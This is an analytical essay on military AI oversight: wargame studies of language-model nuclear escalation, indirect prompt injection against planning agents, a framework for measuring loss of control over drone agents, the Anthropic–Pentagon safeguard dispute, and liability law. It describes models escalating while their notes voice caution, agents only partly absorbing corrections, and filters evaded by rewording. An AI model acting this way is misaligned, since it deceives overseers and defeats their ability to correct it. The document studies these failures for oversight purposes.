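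A model that makes a move in a game has not recommended a real strike, so the move is not necessarily a failure. But an agent in a command post may be unable to tell an exercise from a war, since staff may well train on the same software they will use in combat. By contrast, the area check on a munition blocks any dive outside the permitted area, whatever reason is given for it.

### Nobody can list the actions in advance

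An agent that calls one of twelve tools at each of ten steps can follow 12¹⁰ different sequences, or about 62 billion, not counting variations in what it writes in each call. Engineers cannot check all of these sequences the way they can check every state of a small controller.

Designers can still set a hard limit by taking a tool away. An agent with no tool for redrawing the square, for example, cannot redraw it. But a planning agent needs to send messages, and a message can contain any request. The agent might ask a neighbouring artillery battery to fire at a launcher outside the square. The designers would have permitted every call the agent made, and the munitions' area check would have nothing to block.

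An enemy can also plant instructions in material the model will read, such as a captured document, and the model treats them as part of its task. This is called indirect prompt injection. A red team can test the model on a few hundred such texts, but the enemy will write different ones.

Runtime assurance still keeps each munition inside its geofence, whichever planner chose the course, but no instrument measures whether the language model has misunderstood an order. If a misread order sends all twenty munitions into a dive at once, a supervisor who has 14.5 seconds and needs 12 for each decision can veto only one of them. A single button that stops all twenty would help more than a better display.

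### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the evidence on how language models handle military decisions comes from wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame that tested five models. In each run, eight copies of a model acted as countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from a list of 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and the experimenters found no pattern that would predict it.

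In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

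The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against its own copy, so each side accounts for about 7% of a model's total.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
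| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but signalling means alerts and posturing, not the use of nuclear weapons. The column for tactical use counts every side that reached that level or went above it, so it may include some that only threatened a larger strike. GPT-5.2's 14% for all-out war represents two games. In both, the model chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

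The effect of deadlines matters more for oversight. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so a military that had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when it was losing. That is alarming in an adviser, although the models were playing a game that one side had to win, and no people played it for comparison. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. Payne's results don't reliably predict what a current model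 would do on a real staff, but they are good evidence that a change of framing can transform a model's behaviour.

### Can a supervisor rely on the stated plan?

If nobody can list an agent's actions, the agent can be made to write down its plan and reasons for a supervisor to read, but this works only if the written reasons determine what the agent does.

In Payne's games, models acted as they had publicly signalled about 70% of the time, but this does not settle the matter, because they addressed the signals to an opponent and bluffing is part of the game. The models' private notes are closer to what a supervisor would read. In one, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. In another, GPT-5.2 described multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets".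 A supervisor skimming either note would see caution in it and might approve the plan.

Two notes are too few to show how often this happens, and people can also voice a doubt and then ignore it. Testers could learn more by changing a stated reason and running the model again. If the agent writes that it is avoiding a road because of a clinic, testers can remove the clinic from its notes. If it still avoids the road, something else was behind the choice.

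### Sahoo's framework

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) is an attempt to turn these worries into something a commander can monitor on a screen. Its Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in March 2026, lists six ways of losing control over an agent and assigns a measure to each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads an order differently from what the operator meant | Match between the intended meaning and the agent's reading |
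| Correction absorption | It accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | It trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of a budget for irreversible actions that remains |
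| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent's odd behaviour makes the others defensive and harder to correct | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

The framework has three pillars. The preventive pillar consists mainly of tests and built-in limits, the detective pillar is runtime monitoring, and the corrective pillar is the response when control weakens, such as resetting an agent's beliefs or isolating it from the group. Sahoo divides the work among five actors: developers build the safeguards, procurement agencies verify them, commanders use them, national regulators set standards and audit, and international bodies establish norms.

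Software scales each measure from 0 to 1, where 1 is full control. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and its budget for irreversible ones is frozen. Below 0.4 it needs permission for each action, and below 0.2 it goes to a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the model enforces these restrictions by taking tools away, so the agent cannot remove them by arguing. This external enforcement is the best idea in the framework, and it resembles the separate switch in runtime assurance.

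Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing.

| Minute | What happens | Weakest measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | Response to corrections | 0.92 |
| 23 | False sensor data persuades three drones that a valuable target is near the crossing | Gap in beliefs | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells all drones to disregard it, and one moves only 40% of its sensor time away | Gap in beliefs | 0.58 |
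| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs, and an audit flags the false source | Remaining budget | 0.71 |
| 45 | The commander confirms every drone's state at a scheduled update | Not given | 0.86 |

At minute 28 the score drops below 0.6, and the drones can no longer take any irreversible action. They return to normal operation by minute 45 without abandoning the mission.

### Problems with the score

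The scenario is invented, and Sahoo reports no experiment with a real or simulated agent. The numbers therefore illustrate how the score is supposed to behave, and even in this example the score is not entirely consistent.

The clearest fault concerns the budget. Each drone has a budget of 5, and each action uses between 0 (reading a database) and 1 (sending an authorisation to release a weapon). Once a drone has spent 2, or 40%, the measure of its remaining budget is

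1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Because the score is the lowest of the six measures, it can be no higher than 0.6, however high the other five are. Any further spending takes the score below 0.6, and the rules then freeze the budget. One large action at the threshold could bring total spending to 60%, but the drone can never spend the rest. The dashboard warns about the budget when less than 30% remains, long after the freeze. The rule that an agent must pause when its budget runs out would never apply.

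A commander who noticed this could set every budget two and a half times too high, but then the stated figure would no longer be the real budget. It would be simpler to take the budget out of the score and enforce it as a separate hard limit.

The recovery has a related problem. The score rises from 0.71 at minute 33 to 0.86 at minute 45, but it measures the remaining budget, which should not rise because spending only accumulates. To reach 0.86, the commander would have had to roughly double the drone's budget, and the scenario includes no such increase.

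The measure of corrections is also scaled inconsistently. The disobedient drone made 40% of the change the commander wanted. Sahoo divides this by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but the figures at minutes 0 and 33 imply a target of 1. With that target, the measure and the whole score would both be 0.40, which would put the drones at the threshold for losing nearly all their autonomy.

At minute 28, the gap in beliefs alone set the score at 0.58. The score would have been the same if every drone had obeyed the correction perfectly, so Sahoo is wrong to say that taking the minimum captured the combined effect of two failures. A minimum is a cautious choice, but it doesn't show whether there is one problem or five.

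### Measuring what the operator meant

The first measure, how closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the commander meant, is the hardest to obtain during a mission. Before deployment, a panel of operators writes sample orders and records what each one means, and testers compare the agent's reading with that record. The live score also includes a value for this measure (0.91 at minute 28), but nobody has recorded what the commander meant by that day's order. The average test result on sample orders is weak evidence of how well the agent has read one new order in a situation that an enemy may have manipulated.

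It would be better for the agent to show the commander what it is about to do than to repeat the order back, as pilots do with air traffic controllers, because repeating the words "stay clear" doesn't show how the agent interprets them. For instance, the agent could mark on a map which of ten vehicles near the village it would attack. If the commander would have spared two that the agent marked, they agree on eight cases out of ten, and the order needs rewording. This check is feasible before launch, but much less so each time the agent changes its plan in flight, when a misreading is most likely to go unnoticed.

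The measure of beliefs has a different weakness. It tracks whether the drones and the commander agree, not whether they are right. If the false sensor data had fooled the commander as well as the drones, the gap between their beliefs would have been small and the score high. If a drone had correctly identified an ambulance and the commander had not, the score would have fallen, and a belief reset might have erased the drone's correct identification.

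Sahoo also proposes probes, which are small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary commands. They take little effort and are worth trying. But if an agent obeys all thirty probes in a test, operators can conclude with 95% confidence only that it ignores fewer than about one in ten such corrections. An agent that turns a spare camera when told may also still resist abandoning its main target.

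Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating, that the work might overload operators, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the drones stop. The paper suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random, which would make that harder. A commander whose drones kept stopping mid-mission would still be tempted to switch the score off.

### The limits a developer sets

The most capable language models come from commercial companies, which set their own limits. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. A lawsuit made the safeguards on these models public, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them in detail.

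Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude through training, through software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and through a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a much weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

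In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He said the company was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing military operations, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

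Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. He also feared that the company could disable or alter the model during a war.

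The Pentagon has a serious objection to having to phone a supplier. A crew with 16 seconds to decide has no time to call, and voters cannot remove the supplier's executives. The bans themselves are easier to defend, because a commander can plan around a limit known in advance, as he would with a munition cleared for open desert but not for towns. Allowing "all lawful uses" does not replace the ban on autonomous warfare, since American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

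### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not given it a hearing first. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system. Lin saw no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage one, and pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say "we are very close here" about a contract. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin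 also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require a hostile motive. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had supposedly objected to a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

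The evidence for both incidents looks weak in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. As for the operation, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

The government had meanwhile dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Lin's ruling makes the possibility of updates less worrying, because an update to Claude means a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving.

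Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Amodei had cited much the same unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Training the model to refuse certain requests addresses neither concern, because a user can sometimes get round a refusal by rewording the request, and a refusal can also stop legitimate work without warning. If the Pentagon is worried about black boxes in general, replacing Claude with another language model does not remove that worry.

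On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System.

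### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal, without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so OpenAI's presumably has one. OpenAI's safeguards seem to lie more in software than in the contract. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, so his verdict should carry less weight.

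In principle, a software layer could do more than Anthropic's contract did. Suppose an officer asks a model to choose targets for the twenty munitions and launch them without review. A contractual ban relies on the officer to comply, but a filter can block the request if it recognises what is being asked and the Pentagon cannot switch it off. Claude Gov's monitor only records such requests and does not block them. Rewording the request may also get it past a filter that is itself a language model. Whether OpenAI's layer is theatre therefore depends on who runs it, what it can block, and whether anyone at OpenAI sees the result.

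### Who can see how the model is used?

Almost nobody at Anthropic could check how the Pentagon used its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts or the monitor's risk scores, and could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model, and Anthropic only answered their questions. The company would have learned that an officer had broken either ban only if somebody told it.

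These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company cannot sabotage a model it cannot access. They also mean that Anthropic's bans worked only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them. The military has good reasons to keep a supplier from reading its war plans, but it could still share less sensitive information, such as a monthly count of high-risk prompts by category. It could also assign staff outside the unit that uses the model to read the risk scores, because the monitor cannot intervene and its scores offer protection only if someone reads them.

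In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that any such use would not have broken the company's rules. The rules prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but that ban does not cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve, even if the person reviews the recommendation only briefly.

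## Who is answerable when a safeguard fails?

Suppose one of the twenty loitering munitions dives at a bus and kills nine passengers. Investigators can probably work out who launched it, who was supervising it and who chose its settings. That may not be enough to hold any of them legally accountable, because each kind of liability depends on different facts about what they knew, intended or controlled.

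### Five kinds of liability

| Kind | Who answers | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | The attack broke one of the state's international obligations, and its own forces or agents carried it out |
| Criminal liability | An individual | The person committed or assisted a crime, usually with intent and knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A commander or other superior | The superior had effective control over people who committed crimes, knew or should have known about them, and failed to prevent or punish them |
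| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | The person disobeyed an order or neglected a duty, sometimes only through carelessness |
| Civil liability | A state, company or individual | Usually, a careless act or a defective product caused the harm, and no immunity blocks the claim |

State responsibility is the easiest to establish because no particular person has to be at fault. If the attack on the bus was unlawful, the state must answer for it, whichever engineer or officer caused it. But an honest mistake made after proper precautions may break no rule, so what people knew can still matter. Collecting compensation is harder than establishing responsibility. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

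Criminal liability requires more than ordinary carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and someone who honestly mistook the bus for a launcher did not intend to attack civilians. International judges have sometimes also convicted people for reckless attacks, in which the attacker knows of a serious risk to civilians and goes ahead anyway.

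Command responsibility makes superiors liable when they fail to control subordinates who commit crimes. A munition cannot commit a crime, so if no human subordinate committed one either, the commander who sent it can be liable only for his own decision to launch. Bloomberg News reports that the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The duty is clear, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a commander had committed an offence.

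Discipline has a lower threshold. An American service member can be derelict by neglecting a duty that he knew or reasonably should have known he had. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the attack on a hospital was unintentional.

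Victims' civil claims rarely succeed in American courts. The US government is immune from claims over wartime combat activities. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that helped build the Aegis combat system, and a federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). A supplier also has a defence against many design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. Courts have disagreed about how far contractors' protection extends beyond that defence.

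### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, even if the law granted no immunities. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it learns, neither its maker nor its user can predict and control what it does. He concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

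Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied a similar argument in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, and he rejected three candidates. The programmer may have warned the buyers that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander did not control the weapon's choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

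He had in mind machines much more independent than the munitions, whose recognition software doesn't change during a mission. A commander who knows that software's error rate takes a known risk, much as with artillery shells that sometimes fall short. The argument is stronger against an agent built on a language model, because such an agent can make plans nobody foresaw.

One reply to Sparrow is tracing, which means looking for a person who understood the risk and accepted responsibility earlier. Champagne and Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. This guarantees that someone can be named as responsible, which might be a good reason for a general to resign but is a poor reason to imprison one for something nobody could have foreseen.

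Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest storms, and if they meet a fair standard, they are not to blame when an extraordinary storm destroys it. Likewise, people would be responsible for setting a fair standard for a weapon and meeting it. This is a reasonable way to think about the munitions' error rate, but the standard would have to be much stricter than for a bridge, because the passengers on the bus gain nothing from the munitions.

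The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. Her proposal is more useful to victims than the other replies. It would also give governments a financial reason to buy better safeguards, but it would not help identify a careless official.

### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worried that nobody would be to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries instead that the nearest human operator will be wrongly blamed, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

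One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that attention to the pilots' errors obscured how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer whose order was only one of several causes. But some operators are careless, so an army needs a way to tell whether the fault lies with the operator or with the job it gave them. It could replay the incident for ten other trained crews, with the same screens and the same time limit. If eight of them make the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the job.

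### How safeguards move responsibility

A limit set in design puts more of the responsibility on engineers, buyers and approving officials. It is fair to expect more of them because they usually have time to think and access to test results, but they are also harder to hold to account. Company engineers working in their home country are outside the chain of command, and military courts generally cannot try them. Those courts can try officers in purchasing offices, but for most offences an American court-martial has to begin within five years of the act. If an officer carelessly approved the recognition threshold six years before the munitions hit the bus, that deadline would normally have passed before anyone was hurt.

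Runtime monitoring leaves more of the responsibility with the supervisor and commander than design limits do. Investigators can easily find out who was on duty, and the military can discipline that person within weeks. However, the supervisor may have had only one blurred picture and 2.5 seconds to veto the weapon's dive.

This gives buyers a bad incentive. An official who is unsure about a loose recognition setting can approve it on condition that a supervisor watches every dive. The condition may save some lives, but it also gives the official somebody to blame. A military could discourage this by requiring the official to sign a statement estimating how many wrong dives the supervisor will face and, based on tests, what share the supervisor will stop.

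### Should designers face the same standards as soldiers?

Santoro wants most targeting decisions to be made during design, and in his Modern War Institute article he accepts that accountability must follow. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who attacks a van full of civilians after misreading ambiguous signs faces milder consequences than one who attacks it knowingly or recklessly.

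Santoro would apply the same distinctions to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored a known failure. A procurement officer who skipped proper checks would be more culpable than one who evaluated the system rigorously. Santoro thinks that military justice and the law of armed conflict already contain the frameworks for this, and that states need only extend them to the new roles.

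The principle is fair, and in the Patriot's case it would have directed attention to the people who knew about the classification errors before the war. But the existing frameworks are less ready for it than Santoro suggests. Military justice mostly does not apply to civilian engineers. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps someone else commit a war crime is generally liable only if they acted with the purpose of making the crime easier, and an engineer who cut corners to meet a deadline did not have that purpose.

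Negligence also requires a standard of care, and for military AI the standards are often missing. Because of the gap Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's guidance on training data, an engineer accused of using poor labels could fairly argue that no rule required better ones. Where protocols do exist, following even a weak one could become a complete defence.

Several people may also make small errors that together cause a large one. A labelling team might include too few examples of buses, a tester might run too few flights in dust, and an official might accept the resulting report. Each mistake might be forgivable, and nobody would be rated seriously at fault if Santoro's scale were applied to one person at a time.

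American law already punishes some misconduct by suppliers. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly misstates test results to get paid can owe the government three times what the government lost. The money goes to the government and any whistleblower who brought the case, so the families of the people on the bus would get none of it.

Harsher penalties could also lead engineers to stop writing down the faults they find. The US Air Force addresses this problem in aviation by running two separate inquiries into serious crashes. A safety investigation protects what witnesses say in confidence, while the other inquiry produces findings that can support discipline. An extension like Santoro's would work best with both types of inquiry, written standards, and a named person who accepts each known risk.

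### One strike, three possible causes

The same attack on the bus could lead to quite different cases, depending on which safeguard failed. In all three, the state would be responsible if the attack broke the law of armed conflict. Most of the difficulty is in finding an individual to hold to account.

#### A threshold set too low

Suppose the purchasing office approved the loose recognition setting, at which about two out of three flagged vehicles are not launchers. If the commander knew this and attacked anyway, a prosecutor could argue that he recklessly failed to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. If he was told only that the software finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, he may not have realised that most flagged vehicles would not be launchers. Attention would then move to whoever wrote his briefing and to the official who approved the setting.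 A military official could face discipline for neglecting a duty to examine the figures. The manufacturer would probably be safe from a lawsuit if it had met the specification and disclosed the error rates.

Investigators would need the error rates at both settings, the approval papers, the briefing and the recognition score for the bus. The strict setting flags a tenth as many ordinary vehicles, so without the score, there is about a 90% chance that it would not have flagged the bus. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the munition dived only because of the loose setting. If the score is above both, the munition would have dived under either setting, and the case against the official is much weaker.

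#### An area drawn too wide

Now suppose the setting was strict, but the commander drew the full 10 km square even though his intelligence placed all ten launchers in one 5 km by 5 km quarter of it. If traffic was spread evenly, he needlessly exposed about 750 ordinary vehicles, including the bus. Using only the quarter would have cut the expected number of wrongly flagged vehicles from about 2 to 0.5.

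This is the easiest case for military discipline, because the commander made the choice himself shortly before the attack and had a duty to take precautions. Criminal liability would still require proof that he knew of a serious risk to civilians and went ahead. Courts and investigators judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time, so they would need to know what intelligence he saw, when he saw it and whether his staff proposed a smaller area. He might have a good defence if his information was an hour old. A launcher travelling at 40 km an hour crosses 5 km in under eight minutes, so the wider square may have been reasonable.

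#### An ignored alarm

In the last version, a monitor warned the supervisor that dust was making the pictures unfamiliar, and she did not abort the dive. If she knew what the alarm meant and had time to act, she could face discipline. If she recognised the bus and deliberately let the munition hit it, she could face a criminal charge. Command responsibility could then apply too, for example if her commander knew she had done this before and left her at the console.

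When the alarm sounded is the most important evidence. In a dive from 1,000 metres, an abort works only in the first 14.5 seconds. She had plenty of time if the alarm sounded three minutes before the dive, but only 4.5 seconds if it sounded ten seconds into it, and she may have been looking at another munition then.

Investigators would also need the alarm's history. If it had sounded a hundred times in the previous month and been right twice, her unit would probably have learned to ignore it. The people who knew about the false alarms and left the system in use would then bear more responsibility than she would. To show this, investigators would need maintenance reports, training records and messages about the alarm, and a record of what appeared on her screen.

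### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that it was responsible.

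A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times). According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not adequately verify it. The mission considered this reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Reuters report does not mention AI.

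The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so public knowledge of any role AI may have played comes mainly from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg about a series of failures that began years before the war. American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

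The Maven Smart System therefore received the site with its old military label. The site was later among the recommended targets for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied on the software too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

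Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. All of this fits the officials' account that people supplied a wrong label, software helped process it quickly, and other people trusted the result.

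If that account is right, Minab resembles the earlier example in which the programmers and a commander each assumed the other was dealing with dust. Some users thought Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir, its supplier, considered that the government's job. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier.

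Nobody from Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The team had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Restoring the staff would not have been enough at that pace. If a review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person about 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each.

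The UN mission cannot convict anyone, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Discipline within the American military is more realistic, and would depend on who kept the old label, who excluded the civilian-harm team, and what the officers who approved the target had seen.

The Pentagon's report may answer those questions. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. In October, Hegseth's advisers indicated that they would hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have been released since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing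 it, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline by keeping the investigation open.

### Accountability in the Geneva draft

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS has a separate part on accountability. It says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This responsibility applies throughout a weapon's life cycle, so it could extend to designers and buyers, but the draft does not mention either group or explain how to hold them to account.

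States "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also try to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. States only "should" provide the measures that would give operators a fair chance, which are understandable controls, instructions on using the weapon, and training in what it can and cannot do. A state could therefore comply with the "must" by punishing a supervisor, while treating understandable controls as optional. The two duties ought to have the same force, or the text will encourage the scapegoating that Elish describes.

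Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the measures on controls, instructions and training because they help users understand a weapon. The campaign argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled, but much closer to the truth for individuals.

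Public accounts indicate that people selected the school as a target. If so, the draft would not have covered the Minab strike. Even for autonomous weapons, the duty to investigate has no deadline and does not require a state to publish its findings, so a long internal inquiry like the Pentagon's could satisfy it.

States have until 2028 to improve the text. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines and that Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the November conference.

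## Can other states, courts or the public check the safeguards?

The Pentagon has not released its report on Minab, so outsiders have to rely on satellite images and unnamed officials. A military's own testers may know how well its safeguards work, but they are part of the organisation whose claims are in doubt. A rival government, a judge or a bereaved family needs evidence that does not depend on that organisation's honesty.

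### What inspectors would see

Inspectors from another country who visited the base that stores the twenty loitering munitions could count and weigh them and photograph their aerials. But they could not see whether a supervisor must approve each attack, because that depends on a software setting. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a weapon with no cockpit and no link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone, but a weapon that has a link may not need it.

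Inspecting the software would not settle the question either. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as much too intrusive. Even if inspectors were allowed in and found no autonomous mode, the state could load a version that had one soon after they left.

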